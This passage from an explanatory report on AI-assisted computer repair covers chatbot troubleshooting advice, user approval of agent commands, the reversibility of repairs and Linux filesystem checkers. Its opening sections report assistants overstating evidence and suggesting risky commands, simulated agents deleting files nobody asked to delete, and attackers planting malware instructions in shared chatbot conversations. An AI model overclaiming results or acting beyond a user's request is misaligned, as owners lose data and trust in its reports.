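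For the unsigned app, the last suggestion was a command that turns off two of the Mac's security checks. On Macs with Apple's processors, the app would still not run, so the owner would have given up protection for nothing. Oakley also found some good material. The answer about clone files, for example, began well but then gave a command that finds ordinary duplicates instead.

In the March 2026 trial, none of ChatGPT's five malware checks did what ChatGPT claimed. One command searched the system log for the past 365 days, and ChatGPT added, "If nothing prints, no malware has been removed in the last year." The Eclectic Light Company reports that Oakley's Mac had full log records for only about four days. An empty result was therefore likely whether or not the Mac had removed malware, so it was almost worthless as evidence. The command changed nothing on the machine, but an owner who believed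 the claim might stop looking for malware.

All five of those checks were Terminal commands, although the owner could easily have done two of them in ordinary apps. Google's advice on System Data also gave commands for clearing caches and deleting snapshots. It never mentioned Safe mode, a restricted way of starting a Mac that helps with caches, or Disk Utility, the built-in app that manages snapshots. Oakley's plausible but untested explanation is that language models work in text, and commands are text, while clicks and menus are awkward to describe. Commands do have advantages. The owner can copy them exactly and paste the output back, and redesigns are less likely to make them outdated than directions through menus. Google's System Data answer, for example, sent users to a Storage menu that Apple had since moved.

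These trials are small and informal. One expert chose the questions, several of them for their difficulty, and graded the answers himself. He didn't put the same questions to human advisers under the same conditions, and he warns that asking a question again will produce a different answer. The trials therefore can't give an error rate.

It is even harder to tell how often such advice does damage. *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports the experience of three German repair businesses. A data recovery specialist in Munich had seen several customers whose chatbots encouraged them to run tests on a damaged drive and restart it repeatedly, which can make the damage worse. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had seen no customers harmed by chatbot advice. Kayser-Bril suspects that people paste commands from chatbots with less doubt than they did commands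 from forums, but he calls the argument largely theoretical and knows of no study that tests it on non-programmers.

Criminals have also exploited trust in AI advice. *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, a December 2025 report by the security company Huntress, describes a Mac user who searched for how to free disk space and found a shared ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results. An attacker had created it, and its "safe" cleanup instructions installed malware that steals passwords. Huntress found similar conversations on Grok. The pages were on the real ChatGPT and Grok sites, so checking the web address would not have revealed the fraud.

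### The user as the safeguard

A chat assistant can't run anything itself, and many agents ask before they act. In these cases, a bad command does no harm until someone types or approves it. The user can be a safeguard, but only if they would recognise a bad command and refuse it.

Professionals say they are fairly careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about agents that ask for permission. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

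Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, explains why the company's coding agent would stop asking for approval of each action by default. It describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed.

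Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier that automatically screens each command before it runs blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

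Anthropic also looked at ordinary use, where people approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful review could also produce a rate that high. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People turn down plans for many reasons besides danger, but the rejections suggest that they read a description of the work more critically than a line of code. Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

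The experiment has serious limits as evidence about repairs. Anthropic ran it on its own product and used it to support a decision about that product. The article doesn't report a false alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. The testers were coding in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. An owner whose photographs are on the disk has more reason to read each command carefully, and may see five commands rather than fifty. But the owner probably knows less than a professional tester, and a repair command with one wrong character in a disk name may not look dangerous.

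People outside the software industry did somewhat better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. But 12 of the 34 people in that group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had requested.

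Yan's participants may have caught more than Anthropic's testers did because there were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language. The tasks and participants also differed, so the reason is uncertain. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could have banned whole categories, but 114 of their 140 rules were "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement, including this one, which gave the least protection.

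Real prompts are rarely as clear as Yan's. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show the raw command on a single line, with little to help the user understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and judged that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that did not explain what the command would do to the files. The laptop owner may know which drive holds the photographs but can't use that knowledge if the prompt mentions only `/dev/sda2`.

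There are also good reasons to rely on the user's approval. Administrators are responsible for what they run, and nobody else can take that responsibility for a private machine. Experts also catch errors. Oakley spotted every mistake described above, and Meinichi, whose Arch machine would not start, checked the AI system's theory about the disk identifier before changing anything. Experience seems to change how people supervise agents more than whether they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

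People responsible for a system have a reason to check a command, but being responsible doesn't teach them how. A professional administrator often has training, a tested backup and a spare machine to try commands on. The owner of a home laptop is its administrator because they set it up. Salerno and colleagues found that 56.1% of practitioners would never give an agent root access, which is a sensible limit for coding. Most repairs need root, so an owner who follows the same rule has to type the agent's commands themselves and is no better at judging them.

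## Reversible and irreversible repairs

The harm from a wrong repair depends largely on whether the owner can undo it. A repair is reversible if the owner can return the machine to its earlier state with the tools and backups they have at the time, so the same command can be reversible for one owner but not for another.

Suppose the laptop owner follows an assistant's advice and replaces the disk identifier in the bootloader's settings with a wrong one. An expert with a recovery USB stick can start the machine from it, look up the right identifier with `lsblk -f` and restore it within ten minutes. An owner who has neither a recovery medium nor a second computer to make one may be unable to open the settings file. For that owner, the edit is a hard-to-reverse action, meaning one that the user could not readily undo with the tools and copies at hand.

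A destructive action, which deletes or overwrites data, can be harmless, as when someone deletes a cache that the system soon rebuilds. An action can also be hard to reverse without deleting anything, as when someone sets a new disk password and mistypes it the same way twice.

### What undoing requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the person must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The first two matter most for home repairs. The third applies if an owner posts a recovery key on a forum, because deleting the post doesn't make the key secret again.

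Undoing most commands requires a record of the earlier state. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) uses the term "uniformly reversible" for an action that one fixed sequence of steps can undo, whatever the starting state. Renaming a settings file is close to this, since the owner can always rename it back. If a repair overwrites the identifier inside the file, the owner needs the old identifier to undo it, and a copy of the file made beforehand preserves it.

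Whether an action can be undone also depends on the machine. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. They tested Safari by a different method, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Sufi also reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings of how reversible various agent actions are, with an AI system proposing most of the answers. He agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who would do the recovery.

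Even a reversible action can be costly to undo. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, define an action as reversible within a budget *k* if undoing it costs at most *k*. They calculate two budgets because a recovery can itself go wrong. The "weak" budget is the cost if the recovery goes well, and the "strong" budget is the cost in the worst case. In their example of an AI agent shopping online, undoing the step of adding an item to the cart costs 1. Undoing an order that has already shipped costs 12 at best, of which 10 is for the return. In the worst case the cost has no upper limit, because the agent has to get the item back into the cart and the item may keep selling out.

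Restoring a file from a tested backup has a small strong budget. Running recovery software after a deletion has at most a weak one, since the software may find the file within an hour or never find it. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need a person's approval before any action without an acceptable strong budget. The laptop owner can often do better by making a copy first, which limits the time and effort needed to undo the repair.

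Undoing a change can also destroy later work. In another of their tests, Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a text file, followed by someone else's change to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed both changes every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later change, but when both edits affected the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. Similarly, restoring a whole disk to last week's state erases whatever the owner has written since.

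Some repairs have effects that restoring a backed-up file can't reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as its command. For example, putting back an old bootloader file doesn't restore a boot entry that the repair deleted from the firmware. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical apps, has a separate category for actions that a later step can compensate for but not reverse. Removing a program is often like this, because reinstalling it makes the program work again but doesn't bring back all of its settings.

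Administrators have long wanted a general undo. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes one that let operators of an e-mail store recover from their own mistakes. Few repair commands on a home computer have a similar undo (a later section covers undo systems for agents).

### Four kinds of harm

A wrong repair can destroy data. Suppose an assistant recommends reformatting a partition that contains the owner's photographs and will not mount. Formatting writes a new, empty filesystem over the records of where the files are stored.

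A repair can also destroy evidence. If the owner reinstalls the kernel, the system replaces the faulty boot image before anyone has looked inside it for the missing driver. The laptop may start again, but nobody can tell why the update produced a bad image, and the next update may produce another.

In a lockout, the data are intact but the owner can no longer reach them or administer the machine. For example, an owner might remove their own account from the group allowed to use `sudo`, on a laptop where root has no password. Their documents still open, but restoring the account to the group requires the administrator rights they have just given up.

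The last kind of harm is the removal of a means of recovery, which is easy to miss because the machine may go on working perfectly. For example, an owner may delete older kernels to make room for an update. If the new kernel later fails, the owner can't start an old one as a test or to reach the files. Snapshots can be lost in the same way. Timeshift, a snapshot tool for Linux, saves its snapshots on the main system partition by default, according to its *README.md*. Reformatting that partition destroys both the system and the snapshots that could have restored it.

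These harms often occur together. Reformatting the wrong partition could cause all four.

### Restarts, deletions and delayed failures

Restarting a computer can irreversibly destroy evidence, even though it normally leaves the owner's files alone. According to the Linux manual page *systemd-journald.service(8)*, the logging service first keeps its messages in memory and can move them to disk only after the machine has mounted `/var`, where Linux stores its logs. On most home laptops, `/var` is part of the main filesystem, so when the boot stops at `Failed to mount /sysroot`, the log of that boot probably exists only in memory, and a restart clears it. Even a successful boot may leave no permanent log because, according to Oracle's *Adding Persistent Journal Storage*, the log by default stays in memory and disappears at each restart.

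That loss matters little if the fault is a missing driver, which will produce the same messages at the next attempt. It matters more if a drive drops out for an hour and then returns, like the one phoenix324 described, because the messages may not reappear and the lost log may have been the only record of the problem. The owner can avoid the risk by photographing the screen or copying the log to a USB stick before restarting.

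Deletion is a harder case because it can become irreversible over time. On a traditional hard disk, deleting a file only marks its space as free, and recovery software can often find the contents until something overwrites them. Solid-state drives must erase old blocks before reusing them. The TRIM command identifies which blocks are free so that the drive can erase them in advance.

Many Linux systems send this command on a schedule using `fstrim`, which by default discards every unused block in a filesystem, according to the manual page *fstrim(8)*. Fedora's *Storage* release notes describe a weekly run as the default for new installations and upgrades. A file deleted an hour before that run may be recoverable for only that hour. If the system misses a run, util-linux's *fstrim.timer* makes it catch up after a random delay of up to 100 minutes. So an owner who deletes a file, shuts the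 laptop down for a week and then starts it normally to look for the file may trigger its erasure.

In *Solid State Drive Forensics*, Vieyra, Scanlon and Le-Khac (2019) measured how much deleted data can be recovered from solid-state drives. They bought 12 new drives, two of each model, and ran Windows 10 with TRIM on for one of each pair and off for the other. They then added and deleted large sets of files. They recovered much less deleted data from the drives with TRIM on. Leaving a drive powered on and idle for eight hours made no difference to what they could read, but adding and deleting more files reduced it.

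They also filled ten of the drives and gave each a quick format. Eight then returned only zeros, apart from the new filesystem's own records. The other two still had 83% and nearly 100% of their data, and TRIM was on for the one that kept more. The researchers could not explain this without knowing how the manufacturer's firmware worked. Their tests are several years old and used Windows, so the percentages may not apply to a current Linux laptop. But an owner cannot practically predict how a particular drive will behave, and should treat a deletion from such a drive as final unless there is a copy. A specialist who can read the memory chips directly might still recover something.

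Some repairs appear to work and fail only at the next boot, and that restart alone can make them harder to undo. Timeshift can restore a snapshot from a running system, but the process finishes only after a restart. According to its documentation, the restored system will not boot on machines with older versions of the GRUB bootloader. Before the restart, the owner still has a working system, a web browser and a way to check or correct the bootloader's files. Afterwards, they need a recovery medium. Undoing the change might take five minutes before the restart and half a day after it, if the owner has to borrow a computer to make a recovery USB stick.

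### When a check or copy is worth the time

Copying a disk before every small repair would waste a great deal of time, so the owner needs a way to decide. A check or copy that costs *c* is worth making when:

(1 − p) × q × L > c

Here *p* is the probability that the diagnosis is right, *q* is the chance that a wrong repair does the damage, and *L* is the size of the loss. The left side is the average loss from going ahead without protection. The formula assumes the copy is perfect, so making it replaces an uncertain loss with a certain cost of *c*.

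Suppose a diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right, a wrong repair has a 30% chance of destroying the owner's files, and replacing those files would take 200 hours. The average loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 200, or 12 hours, so it is well worth spending an hour to copy the files first. If the copy has only a 90% chance of restoring properly, it still prevents an average loss of 10.8 hours. Skipping the copy would be justified only if the diagnosis were more than 98% likely to be right.

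Now suppose the owner has a tested backup and could restore everything in half an hour. With the same probabilities, the average loss is 0.03 hours, or just under two minutes. Trying the repair is then reasonable, even though the diagnosis is no better than before.

A check usually removes only part of the risk, so the formula gives an upper limit on the check's value. In the earlier example, trying to boot the older kernel raised the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.50 to 0.64. If *q* and *L* stay at 0.3 and 200 hours, this test takes a few minutes and reduces the average loss by 8.4 hours, from 30 to 21.6.

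The least reliable estimate is *p*. The badly calibrated assistant from the previous section claimed 95% confidence but was right 64% of the time. Its claimed figure gives an average loss of 3 hours, which makes a five-hour copy of a large disk seem not worth making, but the true figure gives a loss of 21.6 hours, so the copy is clearly worthwhile. Nobody has measured *q* for most repairs either. A cautious owner can set it to 1 for any command that deletes or overwrites the only copy of something, and see whether the decision changes.

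The formula also leaves out damage that can occur even when the diagnosis is correct. A 1% chance that the owner types the name of the wrong partition adds 0.8 × 0.01 × 200, or 1.6 hours, to the average loss, which alone would justify an hour of copying. One copy can also protect the owner through several repair attempts, and a wrong first diagnosis often leads to more of them.

Averages can mislead someone with only one laptop. The 12-hour average loss in the first example comes from about 94% of owners losing nothing and 6% losing 200 hours, and many people would give up more than 12 hours to avoid being among the 6%. Some losses also can't sensibly be measured in hours, such as the only photographs of someone who has died. For such cases in environmental policy, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) discusses the principle of paying a premium to keep things as they are while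 gathering more information. Copying a disk serves a similar purpose, because it keeps recovery possible while the owner finds out what is wrong. The formula is most useful for ordinary losses, where it can show that a precaution takes more time than it is worth. When a loss can't be measured this way, the owner should make the copy if they can. Failing drives need special care, and the next section covers how to copy them.

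### What each kind of copy restores

The formula assumes that the copy contains what the repair might damage. Whether it does depends on the kind of copy. A configuration export is a saved record of settings, such as the bootloader's options or a list of installed packages.

| Copy | What it can restore | What it leaves out | If the original drive fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File backup | The chosen files, on the same computer or another | Usually the bootloader, the partition layout and installed programs | Survives if stored elsewhere |
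| Snapshot | The system or a set of files as they were at one moment | Any folders the tool excludes | Usually lost with the drive |
| Disk image | Everything readable on the drive, including partitions, bootloader files and free space that may contain deleted files | Other drives and any sectors that could not be read | Survives if stored elsewhere |
| Configuration export | The recorded settings, once there is a working system to apply them to | Personal files and the programs themselves | Survives if stored elsewhere |

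These copies normally don't restore the firmware's settings, which are not on the drive, but the owner can photograph the settings screens and re-enter the values by hand. Losing an encryption key is more serious. Some laptops keep the key to an encrypted disk in a security chip, and if the chip fails and the owner has no recovery key, an image of that disk is unreadable.

Snapshots cause the most confusion because they resemble backups. Btrfs is a Linux filesystem with built-in snapshots, and its documentation, *Subvolumes*, states that "a snapshot is not a backup". A new snapshot shares all its data blocks with the original, so one bad sector or a mistake with `dd`, a command that writes directly to a disk, can damage both. Btrfs also lets users divide a filesystem into sections called subvolumes. A snapshot of one subvolume does not include the files in any subvolumes nested inside it,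 and shows only an empty folder in place of each.

Timeshift excludes personal files by default so that restoring an old system won't overwrite newer documents. This is sensible for undoing a bad update, but it doesn't protect personal files such as photographs. A snapshot taken while a program is writing data may be inconsistent, so Oracle's *Managing Subvolumes and Snapshots* recommends stopping databases first.

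A disk image is the most complete of the four and the slowest to make. It needs another drive with enough space, and it copies the fault along with everything else. Forensic examiners confirm an image is exact by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from the full contents. Vieyra and colleagues found that the hashes of their images stayed the same while the drives were idle. Even an exact image contains only the data the drive returns to the computer, and a solid-state drive may hold old data in its chips that it no longer returns.

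### Five questions for any repair

A few questions make it possible to compare repairs as different as a filesystem check and a password reset:

1. Does it overwrite data?
2. Does it erase evidence of the cause?
3. Could it lock the owner out?
4. Does it depend on naming the right target?
5. Could it fail late, after appearing to work?

A repair that removes a means of recovery comes under the first question if it deletes a copy, and under the third if it removes a way to access the machine.

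Restoring a system snapshot can cause new problems, even though it is meant to be a safe way to undo changes. The restore overwrites system files that have changed since the snapshot. If the logs are in the same subvolume as the system, they revert too, and the record of the recent fault is lost. An old snapshot can bring back an old login password, which the owner may have forgotten. An owner working from a recovery medium has to choose the right partition to restore. If the owner starts the restore from the running system, a bootloader problem may not appear until the restart, when that system is no longer available to fix it.

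## Filesystem and disk repair

If the earlier lines on the laptop's screen include "Structure needs cleaning", which suggests filesystem damage, an assistant will probably recommend a filesystem checker, a program that finds errors in a filesystem's records and can correct them. Each type of filesystem has its own checker, so the owner first needs to find the type with `lsblk -f`. The general command `fsck` starts the right checker for ext4, the usual filesystem on Ubuntu. For XFS and Btrfs, it normally does nothing and reports success, which the owner could take as proof that the disk is fine.

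### What a checker repairs

A filesystem's metadata records file names, which blocks each file occupies and which blocks are free. A checker compares these records with one another. If they assign the same block to two files, for example, at least one record must be wrong, but the records may not show which. According to *xfs_repair(8)*, the manual page for the XFS repair program, the program deletes both files in that case, which makes the filesystem consistent again.

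Wong explains in *XFS Online Fsck Design* that most Linux checkers mainly aim to make the metadata consistent, "not to maximize the data recovered". Filesystems designed in the twentieth century stored almost nothing twice, so their checkers could only erase files until the errors stopped. Newer designs store enough overlapping information to rebuild many damaged records.

A checker may also find files that no folder lists and move them to a folder called `lost+found`, where `xfs_repair` names each one after its internal number. A photograph might survive there as `131`, with its contents intact but no sign of its old name or album. When this happens to thousands of files, the owner loses the way they were organized.

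A clean result is also weak evidence that the contents of the files are intact. Both ext4 and XFS can detect damage to their metadata, but neither stores checksums (short codes that reveal changes) for file contents, so a corrupted photograph can pass unnoticed. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a task in which the agent has to fix a wrong count in a damaged filesystem's metadata. The agent succeeds only if a second check finds no such error and the original file contents are still there. Someone repairing a laptop should want both too, but the checker reports only on the metadata.

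### Replaying or discarding the journal

Moving a folder changes several records, and a power cut partway through could leave only some of them updated. To prevent this, many filesystems write the planned changes to a reserved area called the journal (the log in XFS) before writing them to their permanent locations. After a crash, the system replays the journal, completing every change that was fully recorded there. A filesystem that looks inconsistent after a power cut may need only this replay, which normally happens automatically at the next mount.

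Discarding a filesystem's journal loses any changes that exist only there. Suppose a laptop crashed while moving a folder, after it had removed the folder's entry from the old location but while the new entry existed only in the journal. Replaying the journal adds the new entry. Without the journal, the folder has no entry anywhere, and the best remaining outcome is that a filesystem checker puts it in `lost+found`.

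According to the manual page *e2fsck(8)*, the ext4 checker, `e2fsck`, normally replays the journal itself and then exits if nothing else seems wrong, and the option `-E journal_only` limits it to the replay. `xfs_repair` can't replay a log. If it finds unfinished changes there, it stops, and the owner has to mount and unmount the filesystem so that the kernel can replay them. The `xfs_repair` manual recommends first making sure that the hardware is reliable. If the mount fails, the owner can erase the log with the option `-L`, but this may cause significant damage, and the manual describes it as a last resort.

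An owner whose laptop stops at `Failed to mount /sysroot` may wrongly conclude that the filesystem cannot be mounted. If the cause is a boot image without the XFS driver, the same filesystem will mount from a recovery USB stick, and `xfs_repair -L` would discard recent changes for no benefit. Provided the drive shows no sign of failing, the owner should therefore try the mount from the recovery medium before considering `-L`.

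Even mounting a filesystem read-only usually replays its journal, which writes to the disk. The mount options `ro,noload` for ext4 and `ro,norecovery` for XFS prevent this, but the files may then appear inconsistent.

The age of the recovery medium matters too. The release notes of E2fsprogs (2026), the project that maintains `e2fsck`, list a bug in which `-E journal_only`, one of the most cautious options, could leave some filesystems corrupted. The developers fixed it in January 2025, but a recovery USB stick made in 2024 may still contain the faulty version.

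### Checking first

All the main checkers can report errors without fixing them, and the difference from a real repair is often one option:

| Checker | Report only | Option that needs the most care |
|---|---|---|
| `e2fsck` (ext4) | `-n` | `-y`, which accepts every proposed repair |
| `xfs_repair` (XFS) | `-n` | `-L`, which erases the log |
| `btrfs check` (Btrfs) | The default | `--repair` |
| `chkdsk` (Windows) | The default | `/r`, which makes repairs and also searches the disk for bad sectors |
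| `fsck_apfs` (Mac) | `-n` | `-y`, which makes every repair it can |

With `-n`, `e2fsck` opens an ext4 filesystem read-only and answers no to all its questions. It also skips the journal, so after a crash it may list errors that a journal replay would have fixed. The results are not valid if the filesystem is mounted. Both problems appear in a Raspberry Pi example from *check a Linux ext2/ext3/ext4 file system*, where the program warns that the partition is mounted and that it is skipping journal recovery, then reports the filesystem as clean.

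Repairing a mounted filesystem is dangerous because the kernel keeps its own version of the filesystem's records in memory and may overwrite the checker's corrections with it. If `e2fsck` asks whether to continue on a mounted filesystem, the "only correct answer" is no, according to its manual. Red Hat's *e2fsprogs* reports that people continued anyway and corrupted their filesystems, and it describes a change that made `e2fsck` refuse to open a filesystem in use. The laptop's main filesystem is in use whenever the system is running, so the owner needs a recovery medium to repair it.

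The `-p` option, which falls between `-n` and `-y`, fixes only what the program can safely fix by itself and stops when it finds something that may need a person's decision. A badly damaged filesystem can produce hundreds of questions, which makes `-y` tempting, but an owner who uses it loses the chance to stop when the repairs start to look drastic. The `-E discard` option, which is off by default, tells a solid-state drive to erase unused blocks after the check. This can destroy recoverable files if the checker has missed a problem.

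**XFS.** Red Hat's *XFS* notes that `xfs_repair` performs all its operations without input from the user, so the report from `-n` is the only way to see the repairs in advance. That report is incomplete, since it misses some errors in the records of free space. The result code can also mislead a script or an agent, because a repair that finishes returns 0 by default, even if it found errors and deleted files.

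**Btrfs.** The Btrfs developers discourage the use of their own repair option more strongly than other filesystem developers do. Arch Linux's *BTRFS-CHECK(8)*, a copy of the manual from July 2026, tells users not to run `--repair` unless a developer or an experienced user has advised it. The program shows a warning and waits ten seconds before it starts, because the written warnings were "shown to be insufficient". A chat assistant's suggestion alone shouldn't count as that advice, because the assistant hasn't seen the user's disk, even though it has probably been trained on more text about Btrfs than most experienced users have read.

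Adding `--force` skips the warning, the wait, and the check that the filesystem is unmounted. The Btrfs manual page *btrfs-check(8)* lists `--force`, `--repair` and `--init-csum-tree` among its "dangerous options". Btrfs stores checksums for file contents, and `--init-csum-tree` calculates new ones from whatever is on the disk now. Damaged files would then match their checksums, and the owner would lose the best evidence of which files were bad. An owner who mainly wants the photographs could more safely use `btrfs restore`, which can copy files from an unmountable filesystem to another drive without changing the original.

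On Windows, `chkdsk C:` checks the main drive and reports errors, `/f` repairs them, and `/r` also searches the whole disk for bad sectors, which puts a heavy load on a drive that may be failing. Official tools can also have serious faults. *Analyzing Configuration Dependencies of File Systems* (2025) cites two reports, one from December 2020, that `chkdsk` damaged filesystems on solid-state drives after a Windows 10 update. An owner could have diagnosed the problem correctly and followed standard advice, but still ended up worse off.

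On a Mac, the First Aid button in Disk Utility checks a disk and tries to repair it. The command `diskutil verifyVolume` checks a volume without repairing it. According to The Eclectic Light Company, AI systems tend to send people straight to `fsck_apfs` instead. An advantage of Disk Utility is that the owner picks a disk by name and size from a list instead of typing an identifier such as `disk3s1`.

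### Repairs that stop halfway

A filesystem check on a large disk can take hours, and a laptop's battery may not last that long. An interrupted repair can do lasting damage. At a high-performance computing centre in Texas, a power cut led to a check of several large filesystems, and a second power cut interrupted the check. The centre suffered severe data loss, and as of 2018 nobody had worked out which step caused it.

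Gatla, Hameed and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust File System Checkers*, systematically tested whether a filesystem checker can recover from an interrupted repair. They let the checker repair a copy of a small damaged filesystem without interruption, recorded everything it wrote, and kept the result as a reference. They then replayed only the first part of those writes on a fresh copy of the damaged filesystem, as if the power had failed at that point, ran the checker again to the end, and compared the outcome with the reference. Any difference meant damage that the second run could not repair. They repeated this for every possible stopping point, first in steps of 512 bytes and then in steps of 4 kilobytes.

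| Checker | Step | Damaged filesystems tested | Simulated interruptions | Interruptions with lasting damage | Filesystems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `e2fsck` | 512 bytes | 175 | 25,062 | 240 (1%) | 34 |
| `e2fsck` | 4 KB | 175 | 3,192 | 37 (1%) | 17 |
| `xfs_repair` | 512 bytes | 3 | 1,127 | 443 (39%) | 2 |
| `xfs_repair` | 4 KB | 17 | 1,409 | 737 (52%) | 12 |

The damage was often serious. Of the 240 cases in the first row, 41 ended with a filesystem that would not mount, 107 with corrupted file contents, and 82 with files missing or moved to `lost+found`.

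The XFS and ext4 samples were made differently, so the table doesn't show that XFS is forty or fifty times as risky. The ext4 samples came from the developers' own test collection, which probably favours damage that the checker can handle well, while the researchers made the XFS samples by flipping two random bits in the metadata. The percentages also aren't the odds for a typical owner, who may never have a power cut during a repair. The test assumed that everything written before the interruption reached the disk intact and in order, so a real power cut can be worse than the ones it simulated.

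With the `-z` option, `e2fsck` saves the old contents of each block to an undo file before overwriting it, so that a second program, `e2undo`, can restore them. Gatla and colleagues found that the option hardly helped after an interruption. In the 512-byte test, all 34 affected filesystems still had lasting damage, and in the 4-kilobyte test the number fell only from 17 to 15.

This happened because `e2fsck` handed the saved block and the repaired block to the operating system, which held both in memory and could write either one to disk first. If the repaired block was written first and the power then failed, the old contents were lost. Forcing each saved block to disk before writing the repair solved the problem, but a check then took up to 9.7 times as long. The researchers' better solution was to write a batch of repairs to a separate log, make sure the log was on disk, and only then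 apply them. This added at most 12% to the running time, and none of the 29 filesystems they retested had lasting damage.

The undo file still has this weakness, as far as its documentation shows. The patch that added it (archived by Openwall, 2015) included a warning that it cannot be used to recover from a power failure or system crash, and the January 2025 manual has the same warning. The release notes from May 2024 to March 2026 don't mention a fix. An owner who lets the repair finish and dislikes the result can still use the undo file, if they saved it on a different drive. Zheng, Zhang and Dajani (2025), in *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems*, report that the same method has since exposed weaknesses in several checkers, and that the tests now include the checkers for Btrfs and F2FS, a filesystem for flash storage. Zheng also worked on the 2018 study.

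The study's findings may be compatible with the `xfs_repair` manual, even though the manual describes interrupting a stuck run as safe. That advice covers a run that has stopped making progress while reading ahead, and according to Gatla and colleagues, `xfs_repair` saves its changes for the end. A run that gets stuck early has probably written little or nothing, but an owner watching the screen can't easily tell how far it has got.

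XFS has changed more than ext4 since 2018. Its newer tool, `xfs_scrub`, can repair a filesystem while it is in use. For many kinds of damage, it builds a replacement record from other metadata and then switches to it in one indivisible step, so a power cut should leave either the old record or the new one. In *xfs_scrub*, Wong (2025) removed the program's experimental warnings, and Oracle's *XFS Online Repair* announced support for it in February 2026. However, a copy of the manual, *xfs_scrub(8)*, still describes the program as experimental, and users in the Fedora forum thread *Kernel 7.0* concluded that Fedora had built its kernel without the repair feature.

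Online repair cannot help the owner of the laptop that will not start, because it requires a mounted filesystem. According to Wong's document, the older kind of repair is the only solution when a mount fails. Before starting that repair, the owner can at least plug in the laptop and copy the partition.

### When the drive is failing

If the drive itself is failing, running a filesystem repair is the wrong next step, even with the correct command. The repair reads records from all over the disk and writes corrections that the hardware may not store properly, and the drive may fail completely during the extra use.

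The repair itself can also cause damage. When `e2fsck` can't read a block, it may prompt the user to choose whether to ignore the error and then whether to overwrite the block. The `-y` option answers yes to both, so `e2fsck` overwrites a block that a slower or repeated read might have recovered. `xfs_repair` is more cautious and aborts on most disk errors. Its manual recommends making sure every block can be read and written before any repair, for example by copying everything to a good disk.

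Most drives keep health records, called SMART data, which the owner can read with `smartctl -a`. They may include the number of sectors the drive has replaced with spares, the number it has failed to read and, for a solid-state drive, how much of its expected life it has used. Reading these records puts almost no strain on the drive, but a long self-test reads the whole surface, so it should wait until the owner has made a copy.

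A bad SMART report is a strong reason to copy the drive at once. A "passed" result is much weaker evidence that the drive is healthy, because it means only that no value has crossed a limit set by the manufacturer, and drives can fail without any warning in the SMART data. Some USB adapters don't transmit this data. Read errors in the kernel's log should therefore count for more than a "passed" result.

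A drive that isn't worn out can also damage a filesystem. Zheng and colleagues describe tests that cut the power to dozens of solid-state drives at random moments. Some drives corrupted data, and some saved writes in the wrong order. Misordered writes are a particular problem for a journal, which protects the filesystem only if the journal entry reaches the disk before the change it describes. The filesystem is then damaged even though the drive's health report may be clean, and an assistant that blames only the drive or only the filesystem will be partly right.

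### Copying the readable parts first

The standard free tool for copying a failing drive is GNU ddrescue. An ordinary copying program such as `dd` normally stops at the first sector it can't read, or can spend hours on one bad patch while the rest of the drive deteriorates. `ddrescue` works in stages:

1. It copies the large areas that read without trouble and jumps past any that return errors.
2. It goes back to the edges of each bad area and reads inwards until it meets an error, which narrows down the damage.
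3. It tries the remaining parts of the bad areas one sector at a time.
4. If the owner asks for retries, it attempts the failed sectors again.

Most of the files are usually safe after the first stage. The owner can postpone the hardest reading with the option `-n`, as in `ddrescue -n /dev/sdX disk.img disk.map`, and run the command again later without `-n`. The file `disk.map` records which parts the program has copied, so a second run continues where the first stopped. It also shows where the gaps are, which later helps to identify damaged files.

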